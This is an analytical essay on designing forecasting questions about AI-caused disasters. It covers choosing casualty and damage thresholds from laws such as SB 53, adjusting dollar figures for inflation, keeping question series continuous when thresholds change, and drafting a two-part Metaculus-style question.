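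### Is a legal cutoff any less arbitrary?

If disasters follow a power law, no size stands out as the point where they become catastrophic. Raising the cutoff from 50 deaths to 100 reduces the rate of qualifying events by the same factor as raising it from 500 to 1,000. Henderson and colleagues make this explicit by using only size to separate cyber events they call "cats" (above $1 billion) from those they call "kittens" (below it).

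People who study disasters choose their cutoffs for practical reasons, and nothing in the data requires those particular numbers. Johansmeyer considered $1 billion because it is "round and intuitively meaningful", but used $800 million because it added two events to a very small dataset. He admits that the choice is "seemingly arbitrary". Henderson and colleagues report that one firm in the insurance industry sets its cutoff for a cyber catastrophe at $250 million in insured losses worldwide, while another sets it at $500 million in the United States alone.

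A clear advantage of using a figure from a law is that the question writer didn't choose it. The forecaster who gives 18% to at least 100 deaths in ten years, with an exponent of 1.38, would give 74% to at least 25 deaths and 7% to at least 200. A question writer could therefore get an alarming headline by choosing 25 or a reassuring one by choosing 200, both round numbers, without saying anything false. Committing to SB 53's figure before seeing any forecasts removes that temptation. Scientists commit to a method of analysis before seeing their data for a similar reason.

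But the protection is incomplete, because the writer still chooses which law or bill to copy, and the proposals range from 50 casualties to 100 deaths and from $500 million to $1 billion. She can also keep the figure of 50 but change "killed or seriously injured" to "killed" without saying so, which could change the forecast more than doubling that figure would. Readers can check for this only if she names the exact text she copied and says what she changed.

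The legislators gave no public reason for choosing 50, so their choice was no less arbitrary than hers would have been. Using their figure gives her some assurance that it wasn't chosen to produce a particular forecast. That is useful on a contested subject, but it doesn't make 50 a better cutoff than 40 or 75.

### Several cutoffs, or all of them

Any single cutoff discards information. With a threshold of more than 50 casualties, a year with no disasters and a year with one that causes 49 casualties both count as no, while disasters with 51 and 5,000 casualties both count as yes. A single cutoff can also hide disagreement between forecasters. Two forecasters might both give a 33% chance of an event with at least 50 casualties in ten years, one assuming a power-law exponent of 1.38 and the other 0.5. For an event with at least 5,000 casualties, the first would give 0.07% and the second 3.9%,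 so they differ by a factor of more than 50 on the disasters that matter most.

The obvious remedy is to ask about several cutoffs, such as 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 casualties. One of them can be the legal figure, so officials still get the number they recognize. Asking about several also helps reveal inconsistent forecasts, since reaching 100 casualties can't be more likely than reaching 50. A reader can estimate the forecaster's exponent from any two of the forecasts. If she gives a 41% chance of reaching 50 casualties and an 18% chance of reaching 100, the exponent is about 1.4, and her forecast for 75 should be about 26%.

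The way forecasts are scored helps explain what the extra cutoffs add. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict the casualties in the worst AI disaster of the next ten years. The table gives their Brier scores at four cutoffs if that disaster causes 60 casualties and if it causes 3,000.

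| Cutoff | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ana's score, 60 casualties | Ben's score, 60 casualties | Ana's score, 3,000 casualties | Ben's score, 3,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 70% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| More than 50 | 40% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| More than 100 | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| More than 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
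| Total | | | 0.49 | 0.86 | 2.05 | 1.46 |

At SB 53's casualty figure, Ana and Ben always get the same score. Across all four cutoffs, Ana scores better if the worst disaster has 60 casualties, because she expected a moderate disaster, while Ben scores better if it has 3,000, because he gave more weight to a very large one.

The continuous ranked probability score extends this sum to every possible cutoff. The forecaster gives a full distribution, F(x), which is her probability that the result will be x or less. If the actual result is y, her score is

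CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question with its cutoff at x, and the integral adds them all up. No single cutoff can decide the score. If a damage estimate moves from $944 million to $1.02 billion, the score changes slightly, whereas the answer to a question at $1 billion would flip.

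This still involves an arbitrary choice, because the score depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, every additional casualty counts equally, so the range from 100 to 1,000 has more than 20 times the weight of the range from 10 to 50. With a tail as heavy as the one Malavasi and colleagues found for company losses, the integral can also be infinite, which makes the score useless. This happens if the exponent is 0.5 or less. A logarithmic scale that starts at one casualty solves that problem. It gives each tenfold increase the same weight, so choosing it means deciding that going from 10 casualties to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

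Forecasting a distribution is also harder, because a forecaster may have a view about 50 casualties and no idea about 5,000. Carlini's question on Manifold, which divides harm into bands, had attracted only three traders. Ten cutoffs also don't give ten times as much evidence about who forecasts well, because one disaster settles all of them together. For a small platform, three or four cutoffs would recover much of the information lost with a single cutoff, including whether a forecast of 40% is about accidents with 60 casualties or disasters with thousands.

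## What does inflation do to a fixed dollar threshold?

A cyberattack that destroys $900 million of equipment this year falls short of SB 53's $1 billion damage figure. If prices rise by 3% a year, destroying the same equipment in four years will cause more than $1 billion in damage, even if AI has become no more dangerous. A question writer who copies the $1 billion figure without adjusting it for inflation sets a threshold that becomes slightly easier to reach every year.

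### How fast $1 billion shrinks

If annual inflation is i, $1 billion after t years is worth $1 billion / (1 + i)^t in base-year dollars. At 3%, that is $744 million after ten years and $478 million after 25.

The effect on a forecast depends on how many more events qualify as the threshold falls. Suppose qualifying events start at a rate of 0.02 a year and the tail exponent is 1, so halving the threshold doubles the rate. If the threshold is in real dollars, the expected number of events in 25 years is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39%. If it is in nominal dollars, the rate grows as the threshold shrinks, and the expected number in T years is

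N = r0 × ((1 + i)^(aT) − 1) / (a × ln(1 + i))

At 3% inflation, the expected number of events in 25 years is about three-quarters, and the chance of at least one is 52%, up from 39% without inflation. A heavier tail weakens the effect, because fewer events lie just below the threshold. With an exponent of 0.74, the figure from the cyber insurance claims, the chance rises only to 49%.

US inflation has recently been close to 3% or somewhat higher. In *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Economics from the Top Down, 2025), Blair Fix calculates from the consumer price index that $10,000 in 1980 was equivalent to about $40,600 in 2025, a rise of 3.2% a year. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, put the cost of 2021's billion-dollar disasters at $145.0 billion in 2021 dollars. Climate Central's *Time Series* now lists the total for that year as $174.06 billion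 in 2026 dollars. The 20% increase, or 3.7% a year, gives a rough idea of inflation since 2021, though some of it could come from revised damage estimates.

| Annual inflation | $1 billion after 10 years | $1 billion after 25 years | 25-year chance of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | 39% |
| 3% | $744 million | $478 million | 52% |
| 3.2% (1980 to 2025) | $730 million | $455 million | 53% |
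| 3.7% (2021 to 2026, estimated) | $695 million | $403 million | 56% |

On the same estimate, the $1 billion in Metaculus question 7814, which is in 2021 dollars, is already about $1.2 billion at today's prices.

A nominal threshold also makes people forecast inflation when they mean to forecast only AI. Two forecasters might agree on everything about AI, but one expects 2% inflation for the next 25 years and the other expects 5%. In this example, the first should answer 48% and the second 62%, and someone reading their answers would naturally think they disagreed about AI.

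### Which AI bills adjust for inflation?

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million harm figure for inflation. In the final text the Legislature passed, the clause that does this is in the definition of "critical harm". A separate clause adjusts the figure for the cost of training a model, so a reader who finds only that one could wrongly conclude that the harm figure was fixed.

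Both clauses would have adjusted their dollar figures every year from January 1, 2026, using California's consumer price index for the previous year. They would have rounded the results to the nearest $100, even though the damage estimates people would compare with them can be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. At 3% inflation, the harm figure would have passed SB 53's $1 billion in 2049.

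AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no inflation clause, and the law's annual review doesn't cover the damage figure. The amended RAISE Act has no inflation clause either (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), but its review is broader. From 2028, the office that administers the act must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends. These could include a new damage figure, though legislators would still have to pass the change.

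Nobody seems to have explained publicly why SB 53 dropped the inflation clause. A fixed figure is simpler, and legislators may not have worried about inflation eroding it because they could amend the law later. A forecaster answering a question with a 2050 deadline can't assume the threshold will be adjusted.

### Fifty people are still fifty people

Inflation doesn't affect SB 53's casualty figure. An event that kills or seriously injures 51 people will meet the threshold in 2050 just as it does today. But inflation makes the damage figure easier to reach, so a growing share of the events that meet an either-or threshold will gradually come to do so through damage.

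At the US Department of Transportation's value per death, $1 billion is equivalent to about 76 deaths. If that value rises by 3% a year with prices and the law stays the same, $1 billion will be equivalent to 50 deaths after about 14 years and 36 after 25. By then, the damage half of the threshold will be easier to reach than the death half.

Inflation will also change the mix of qualifying events. Suppose events that meet the casualty threshold and events that meet the damage threshold each start at a rate of 0.02 a year, and no event meets both. With a tail exponent of 1, the damage events will become about twice as common after 25 years of 3% inflation, and their share of the total will rise from 50% to 68%. A forecaster who sees the combined probability rise might mistakenly think AI has become more likely to kill people, even though the increase comes entirely from higher property prices.

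### The record of billion-dollar weather disasters

The United States has decades of experience with a $1 billion damage threshold. In the late 1990s, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing a list of weather disasters that did at least $1 billion in damage. The list originally used nominal dollars, according to *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* (Pielke, 2024). NOAA started adjusting for inflation in 2011, after critics complained that the list was misleading. They had a good point, because a storm that did $250 million of damage in 1980 was about as costly, adjusted for consumer prices, as a billion-dollar storm in 2025.

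NOAA retired the list in May 2025, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates and staffing changes", according to FOX Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central*. Climate Central, a nonprofit, took over that July and kept the method and the lead scientist, Adam Smith. By September 2026, Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* had counted 453 disasters since 1980, costing more than $3.2 trillion in total. A question that named NOAA's website as its only source would have needed a new source.

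The inflation adjustment restates every past cost in the current year's dollars. Older disasters join the list when they "inflate" past $1 billion, as Climate Central's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts it. Within any one edition of the list, the threshold is therefore the same real amount for 1985 as for 2025.

The list's CPI adjustment doesn't help someone forecasting future disasters. A storm in 2036 will join the list if it costs $1 billion in 2036 dollars, which at 3% annual inflation is only $744 million in 2026 dollars. A question about whether the list will include a certain kind of disaster in 2036 therefore has a nominal threshold. To get a real threshold, the question writer has to fix the base year in the question.

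The adjustment also works only if somebody has recorded the smaller disasters. NOAA's edition in 2021 dollars listed 323 disasters up to the end of 2021, and Climate Central's current table has 330 for the same years. With a tail exponent of 1, a 20% rise in prices should have added about 65 older disasters, not seven. Weather damage may have a different exponent, and corrections may have removed some disasters, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many small, old disasters are missing.

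Pielke suspects a related problem, that the accounting may have changed. He found that the number of disasters costing between $1 billion and $2 billion was fairly constant until 2007 and then rose sharply. In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, he adds that 55 of the 91 disasters NOAA had added since 2020 would have cost less than $1 billion at 1980s or 1990s prices. Counting them is consistent with the adjustment, which is meant to treat equal real losses equally, but becomes a problem if equally costly disasters from the 1980s never made the list.

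### More to destroy

Adjusting for inflation doesn't account for growth in the amount of property a disaster can destroy. NOAA estimated that Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, caused $58.9 billion in damage in 2023 dollars. An estimate that also accounts for growth in population and wealth since 1992 is $119.9 billion. Pielke uses the difference to argue that NOAA's disaster list can't show whether the weather is getting worse. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that the value of property at risk grew by about 2.3% a year on top of inflation, though they may also differ in how they measured the original damage.

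In the earlier example, suppose the property exposed to damage grows by 2% a year in real terms and losses grow in proportion. That growth alone would raise the 25-year chance of a billion-dollar event from 39% to 48%. Adding 3% annual inflation would raise it to 63% if the threshold is nominal. Setting the threshold in real dollars would bring the chance back only to 48%, because it adjusts for inflation but not for the growth in exposed property.

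Pielke found that the average loss per disaster on the list had fallen by about 80% since 1980 as a share of GDP. Fix replies that the threshold causes this decline. GDP has grown faster than consumer prices, so even an inflation-adjusted $1 billion is a shrinking share of the economy, and disasters that are smaller relative to GDP qualify each year. He compares the list to a university whose average grades fall because it has started admitting weaker students.

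Fix then counted only disasters that cost more than about 0.008% of GDP, a threshold that grows with the economy. The average loss as a share of GDP no longer had a trend, but the number of disasters was rising. He admits that 0.008% is arbitrary. His result is a good reason to reject Pielke's trend in the average loss, but he doesn't try to establish whether the count is rising because of climate change or because property prices have risen faster than incomes.

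The people behind the list have never denied that exposure matters. Pielke quotes a paper that Smith co-wrote more than a decade before Pielke's critique, which found that the upward trends were much weaker after correcting for exposure. In his reply to the critique, which appears in Revkin's *NOAA responds to peer reviewed critique*, Smith attributed several of Pielke's points to misunderstandings and wrote that NOAA was working to add data on exposure and vulnerability. NOAA also said the list was meant to show the effect of extreme weather on the economy in inflation-adjusted dollars. That is a fair defence of the list, but it does not justify officials citing the rising count as evidence of climate change.

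*Methodological issues in natural disaster loss normalization studies* criticizes a common assumption in correcting for exposure, that losses rise in proportion to wealth. If better building codes make losses grow only as wealth to the power of 0.7, doubling the wealth in a hurricane's path raises the damage by 62%, and a researcher who doubles the old losses will make past hurricanes look worse than they were.

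The right correction is even less clear for AI. The relevant exposure is the property that AI systems can damage, which could grow much faster than GDP as companies let them run more warehouses and payment networks. A forecaster who wants to know how much harm AI will do should leave this growth in, since it is one of the main reasons the harm might increase. She should correct for it only if she wants to know whether each AI system is becoming safer. She would then need a measure of AI use, because a threshold set as a share of GDP would correct for growth in the economy instead.

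### Nominal or real dollars?

Inflation lowers the real amount of damage needed to reach a fixed dollar threshold. Adjusting the threshold for inflation prevents this, but the question then no longer matches the law. Suppose an AI incident in 2036 does $1.2 billion in property damage, after ten years of 3% inflation. That exceeds SB 53's $1 billion figure, so an official asking how likely such an incident is would expect the question to resolve yes. The damage is $893 million in 2026 dollars, so a question with an inflation-adjusted threshold would resolve no.

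Even a nominal question needs a sentence about inflation, because damage estimates can appear years later in a different year's dollars. This wording would work:

> The incident must cause more than $1 billion in property damage in nominal US dollars. The threshold is not adjusted for inflation. A damage estimate in another year's dollars will be converted to the dollars of the year in which the incident began, using the annual average of the US Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U).

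A writer who wants to set a threshold in real dollars has to choose a price index, a base date and a release of the data. The Climate Central estimates use the CPI from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is a sensible default. The main alternative, the GDP deflator, covers everything the economy produces and has risen more slowly. By Fix's figures, $1 billion in 1980 was equivalent to $4.06 billion in 2025 using the CPI but $3.38 billion using the deflator. Damage of $3.7 billion in 2025 would therefore meet a threshold of $1 billion in 1980 dollars under the deflator but not under the CPI, so "adjusted for inflation" isn't precise enough.

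December 2025 is a good base date for a question based on SB 53, because the law took effect the next day after that month ended. The question can also borrow SB 1047's method of updating the figure each January, so that nobody has to wait for the end of the year to find out what the threshold was:

> The incident must cause more than $1 billion in property damage in December 2025 dollars. For an incident that begins in year Y, the threshold is $1 billion × (CPI for December of the year before Y ÷ CPI for December 2025). "CPI" means the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, US city average, all items, not seasonally adjusted, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics first published it. If the Bureau published no figure for a December, the figure for the most recent earlier month applies. The threshold applies to damage in year Y dollars.

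If the index is 20% higher in December 2031 than in December 2025, the threshold for an incident in 2032 is $1.2 billion. The question should state the casualty figure separately, since the formula doesn't apply to it.

Specifying the release matters even more if the question relies on damage figures that someone else has adjusted. When Pielke compared NOAA's 2022 and 2023 editions, the cost of most disasters had risen by 4.5% to 6%, but nine had risen by 6.6% to 145%, and one had fallen by about 75%. An inflation adjustment alone would have changed them all by the same percentage. In *Billion Dollar Disasters*, which covers NOAA's formal response to his complaint, Pielke says the agency later promised better documentation. A question writer can avoid the problem by using the original estimate and converting it herself.

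The choice between a nominal and a real threshold hardly matters for questions with short deadlines. The table uses the earlier example, with 3% inflation, a starting rate of 0.02 a year and a tail exponent of 1. The last column gives the share of events at the end of the period that would exceed the nominal threshold but not the real one.

| Deadline | Chance with real threshold | Chance with nominal threshold | Events that only the nominal threshold counts |
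|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.9% | 4.0% | 6% |
| 5 years | 9.5% | 10.2% | 14% |
| 10 years | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| 25 years | 39% | 52% | 52% |

Over five years, using a nominal threshold instead of an inflation-adjusted one changes the forecast by less than a percentage point, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in damage estimates. A question writer with a 2031 deadline can therefore copy SB 53's nominal figure without worrying much. Over ten years, the difference is about three points, and a quarter of the events that exceed the law's figure by then would fall short of it after adjusting for inflation. Over 25 years, the choice of threshold can change the forecast as much as a serious disagreement about AI.

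When a question is repeated, the effect of inflation depends on the length of the series rather than each question's deadline. Suppose a platform asks every January whether a billion-dollar AI incident will happen that year. Inflation hardly affects any single answer, but after 20 years of 3% annual inflation, a forecaster whose beliefs about AI hadn't changed would raise the forecast from 2.0% to 3.5%. A reader comparing the first and last answers would see a 75% increase in risk, all of it due to inflation.

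## What happens to an older question series when the threshold changes?

Replacing an old threshold with a legal figure changes it all at once, whereas inflation changes the real value of a dollar threshold by only a few percent a year. After the replacement, nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether people have changed their minds about AI or are just answering a different question.

### What a series is for

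A survey held once records what people believed that month, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives this as a reason for going back to the same people for years. Suppose a group gives a 20% chance of an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths in the next ten years, and a year later gives 40% for the following ten. The group has become much more worried. But if the writer lowered the threshold to 50 deaths in the meantime, the increase has two parts:

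new(50) − old(100) = [new(50) − old(50)] + [old(50) − old(100)]

The first bracket is the change in belief, and the second is the effect of changing the question. No question in the first year used a threshold of 50 deaths, so old(50) is unknown and we can't tell how much of the 20-point increase comes from each.

Forecasts can change even if the question's wording stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an event will happen within ten years, and assumes the risk is constant. If the deadline is fixed and the event doesn't happen in the first year, her forecast should fall to 18% because less time remains, so a drop of that size doesn't show that she is less worried.

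The wording of surveys of AI researchers has sometimes changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier estimates of when AI will reach human level. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, however, two follow-ups to an influential 2018 survey used slightly modified questions, and another survey modified many of its milestones. Small edits like these may not explain a large shift in the estimates, but they might explain a shift of a year or two.

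### The same question, nine months later

LEAP has repeated one of its own questions. In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how much AI would have affected society by the end of 2040 by spreading their probability over the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 5 is a successful product in its own category, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists answered the question again in Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

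The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two waves using the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both, and also gives the change among the public.

| Group | Mean expected level, Wave 1 | Mean expected level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
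| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of matched experts whose most likely level was 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Because the same people answered the same question, a new definition or different respondents can't explain the increase.

The change was still small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one and 11% fell by more than one. If those shares refer to the 264 matched people, about 40 made a large move up and 29 a large move down. Tossing 69 fair coins would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The large moves alone are therefore weak evidence of a real shift, and the case for one depends on the many smaller moves.

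Matching also can't remove every effect of running a panel. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, interviewed the same people every year and went from 23 participants to 19. Both of its collection researchers left, one of them strongly resistant to AI, so some of the apparent softening among the rest may come from their absence. The study also warns that annual interviews may have led people to pay more attention to AI and to rehearse a story of personal change. Similarly, LEAP participants can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, and some may have moved towards the crowd. Still, these effects are much less of a concern than a new threshold would have been.

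### Converting an old forecast

A writer who has already switched thresholds might try to convert the older forecasts to the new threshold with the power-law model. Under that model, a 20% forecast for at least 100 deaths becomes 36% for at least 50 if the tail exponent is 1, and 45% if it is 1.4. If the group's first forecast at the new threshold is 40%, its estimate has risen by four percentage points under the lower exponent but fallen by five under the higher one, so the conversion can't establish the direction of the change.

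Switching to SB 53's casualty figure is worse, because the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If including injuries doubles the number of qualifying events, the converted forecast is 59% or 69%.

A platform that has kept only the mean of its forecasts can't convert them properly to the new threshold, because converting the mean gives a different result from converting each forecast and then taking the mean. For example, forecasts of 5% and 35% have a mean of 20%. With an exponent of 1, the two forecasts become 10% and 58%, which have a mean of 34%, while converting the 20% directly gives 36%.

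A real switch would usually change several things at once, which no single exponent can account for. Moving Metaculus question 7814 to SB 53's figures, for example, would lower the casualty number and add serious injuries, both of which make a yes more likely. It would also replace economic damage with property damage, which makes a yes less likely, and 2021 dollars with nominal ones, which makes a yes slightly more likely.

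### Asking both questions at once

It is much better to have the same forecasters answer the old and new questions at the same time. Each person's two answers then give her own estimate of how many times as many events the new threshold would count:

k = ln(1 − p_new) / ln(1 − p_old)

If a forecaster gives 20% at the old threshold and 36% at the new one, k is 2. This calculation assumes that events occur independently, but it doesn't require an exponent from terrorism or cyber insurance.

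Suppose 25 people answer both questions. Their typical k is 2.3, calculated by averaging the logarithms so that a few extreme answers don't dominate, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. The 95% interval for the typical k is then about 1.9 to 2.8, so an old forecast of 20% converts to 40%, with a range of 34% to 47%. With only six people and the same typical k and spread, the range would be 26% to 58%. The writer should publish this range next to the converted forecast. The range accounts only for which forecasters happened to answer, and all of them could be wrong about the gap.

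The six-person range is wider than the 36% to 45% range from the two exponents. That doesn't make the exponents more accurate, because their range covers only two possibilities, neither of which came from forecasts about AI.

Having the same people forecast at both the old and new thresholds is essential. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, reports that traders gave a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000. These can't both be right, because 10,000 deaths would also meet the lower threshold. But each market had fewer than 15 traders, and the two markets may have had different ones.

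The post also subtracts Metaculus' 25% for the larger disaster from its 80% for the smaller one, to get a 55% chance of a disaster between the two sizes. But the two questions had very different numbers of forecasters, so part of that gap could come from different people answering each question.

Metaculus can group related questions on one page, which makes inconsistent forecasts easier to notice. But users don't have to answer every question in a group, so the writer should calculate the gap between the forecasts on two questions using only users who answered both.

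LEAP would be a good place to try this. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked the panel about an event with at least 50 deaths, and adding a question about 100 deaths would add little to the length of a survey that took the median expert 44 minutes in the early waves. I would keep both questions for at least a few waves, because the gap between the two forecasts can change. If forecasters began to expect one enormous cyberattack instead of many moderate accidents, a conversion between the thresholds estimated in 2027 would be wrong by 2029.

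### Following the law or freezing it

A writer could try to avoid choosing by defining the threshold as whatever the law currently requires. Here is what would have happened to a series that tracked the main California bill and, once both states had a law, New York's as well.

| Date | Legal event | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California passes SB 1047, with "mass casualties" or at least $500 million | None; this is the starting point |
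| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | No threshold at all |
| July 2025 | SB 53's draft has more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion | A casualty number appears and the damage figure doubles |
| September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law with more than 50 casualties and a single-incident rule | The casualty figure halves and less harm can be added together |
| December 2025 | New York signs a law with 100 or more casualties | Two states' laws disagree |
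| March 2026 | New York adopts California's figures | The disagreement ends |

That is five breaks in less than two years. A forecaster whose views about AI never changed might have lowered her forecast for the damage figure from 31% to 20% when it doubled, and raised her forecast for the casualty figure from 20% to 45% when it halved. (These forecasts assume exponents of 0.74 for damage and 1.4 for casualties.) Her answers would have changed only because the California Legislature changed the thresholds, so reading them as a history of opinion about AI would be a mistake.

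A series limited to enacted laws would have changed thresholds less often, but it could not have started until September 2025. The question writer would also have to decide whether a law counts from the day the governor signs it or the day it takes effect. Those dates are three months apart for SB 53 and nine months apart for New York's amendments.

A question writer can instead freeze the figure by naming the law's text and a date. LEAP does something similar in a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. If the developer changes the original problems, the institute will commission a test on the set as it stood in April 2025. Freezing a law is easier, since the writer only needs an archived copy.

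If California lowers its figure to 25 in 2029 and an AI incident kills 30 people in 2030, a question that follows the law resolves yes, and one frozen at the old figure resolves no. An official who wants to know whether an event will occur that counts as catastrophic under the law in force at the time needs the first kind of question. For a series about AI risk, I think the frozen version is clearly better, and the writer can add a new question at 25 when the law changes.

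### What the platforms allow

Platforms let administrators edit a question after it opens, mostly to fill a gap in its wording. Metaculus considers fairness to forecasters first. It may clarify a question that hasn't been open long, has conflicting criteria, or lacks a detail that administrators can add without changing the meaning much. Under its guidelines, administrators typically put such changes in the question body and the comments. Lowering a threshold from 100 deaths to 50 fits none of these cases, except perhaps in the question's first few days.

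The forecasting site Good Judgment Open has a similar practice. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it adds an official clarification to the question's description with the release date. It may void the question in a serious controversy. The prediction market Polymarket can issue an "Additional context" update after trading has begun, but only in rare circumstances that nobody foresaw, according to its *How Are Markets Clarified*. In its guide for moderators, Manifold tries to balance the clarity of a market in progress against the autonomy of its creator.

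The rules for changing a question are more formal when money is at stake. On Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on real-world events, adding a new source agency to a contract can require an amendment under Part 40 of the federal futures regulations. The exchange can clarify its instructions for finding the data at any time, because those instructions aren't binding.

A question whose threshold follows the law would avoid these restrictions, since the threshold could change without anyone editing the question, but forecasters would be no better off. If Congress overrode the state laws and left no threshold, Metaculus might have to annul the question, as it does when events overturn a key assumption, and nobody would get a score.

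### When the old series isn't worth much

The old series may not be worth preserving. Question 7814's figure of 100 deaths is a round number and probably no better founded than the 50 in SB 53. If few people have used the question, there may also be no useful forecasting history to keep.

A change in the average forecast is harder to distinguish from chance when fewer people answer. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and that different people answer each time. With 136 forecasters, the number on question 7814 in January 2025, a change of more than about 6 points is probably not chance. The change must be about 11 points with 37 forecasters, the number on the question's larger companion, and about 40 points with three, the number of traders on Manifold's copy of Carlini's question.

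Whether to keep the old threshold also depends on how long the question has been open. Five years of forecasts can show how people reacted to several generations of AI models, and nobody can go back and collect those forecasts at a new threshold. If the question opened last month, its organizers can simply restart it with the new threshold.

Sometimes the old question is too flawed to repeat. LEAP excluded a question about AI tutoring in schools from its analysis because so many respondents had misinterpreted it, and repeating it for continuity would only have produced more misreadings.

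I would keep question 7814 because it has a respectable number of forecasters and a history going back to 2021, and I would not lower its threshold. The forecast was 80% in autumn 2025. If deaths were driving it, halving the death figure could raise it to 96% with an exponent of 1, leaving little room for it to rise further if concern grew.

### A question with both thresholds

This draft is for a panel or a Metaculus question group. The original question 7814 should stay open, unedited, next to it.

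> **Will an AI malfunction cause a disaster before January 1, 2032?** Forecasters give a separate probability for each of two parts. **Part A**, the older threshold, requires an event that causes at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 US dollars. **Part B**, which uses the legal figures, requires an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in nominal US dollars. For either part, the event must begin on or after January 1, 2027 and reach the threshold before January 1, 2032. An AI system of any kind must precipitate the event by behaving unexpectedly. Harm that a person ordered the system to cause does not count, nor does harm due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. Separate accidents do not add up, even if they share a flaw, but one continuous failure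 or attack that does harm in several places is one event. Part B takes only its figures, and the kinds of harm they measure, from the definition of "catastrophic risk" in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code as it stood on December 1, 2026. Later amendment, repeal or preemption does not change Part B. A "serious injury" is a physical injury that requires at least 24 hours in hospital, and each person counts once. For Part A, damage is converted to 2021 dollars using the annual average CPI-U for 2021 and for the year in which the event began. Part B uses the dollars of the year in which the event began, with no adjustment to the threshold. Falls in share prices count for neither part. Both parts are resolved using official investigations and major news organizations' reports published by July 1, 2032. If credible damage estimates differ, their median is used. If the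 cause or the casualty count is still too unclear to decide a part, that part resolves as Ambiguous.

Part A keeps the older question's "at least", its count of deaths and its 2021 dollars, because changing any of these, even to improve it, would start a new series. Part B keeps SB 53's "more than" to match the law.

The forecast for Part B needn't be higher than the one for Part A, because the legal figures aren't always easier to reach. A malfunction that costs shops $3 billion in lost sales but damages no property counts for A and not for B. A writer who wants to isolate the effect of the casualty number can add a third part that changes the casualty threshold to at least 50 deaths and otherwise matches A.

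The dates are absolute because people may read a question years after it was written, as Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* points out. The end date matches the older question's, so both questions always have the same amount of time left.

Both parts use the scope conditions that *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports for question 7814. If Part B used SB 53's conditions instead, the gap between the answers would reflect both the size of the harm and the kind of AI involved. However, a yes on Part B wouldn't show that the event met the law's full definition, so calling Part B a forecast of an "SB 53 catastrophe" would be inaccurate.

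Question 7814's title refers only to "an event". The one-event clause adds detail without changing the meaning much, and Metaculus permits that kind of clarification. It carries a small risk to continuity, since some earlier forecasters may have had a series of crashes in mind.

The legal text clause repeats the figures in the question and uses the citation only to show where they came from. The checklist discourages making one question's criteria depend on another's because a link hides details that forecasters need to read, and a bare link to a statute would also hide them. The clause also specifies what happens if California changes the figures.

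I chose the figure of 24 hours in hospital, so it should not be presented as the law's. The definition affects only Part B, because Part A counts deaths.

The dollar clause puts parts A and B on different bases, which is awkward but necessary for A to match the old series and B to match the law. The checklist generally recommends inflation adjustment for questions that resolve ten or more years out, and this one has a five-year window. The draft needs a separate sentence excluding changes in share prices because a commenter on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when DeepSeek's model went viral would count as damage.

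The evidence clause gives investigators six months after the deadline, and its median rule means an administrator doesn't have to choose among damage estimates. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. It makes exceptions for important questions, and a question about a disputed AI disaster would probably need one.
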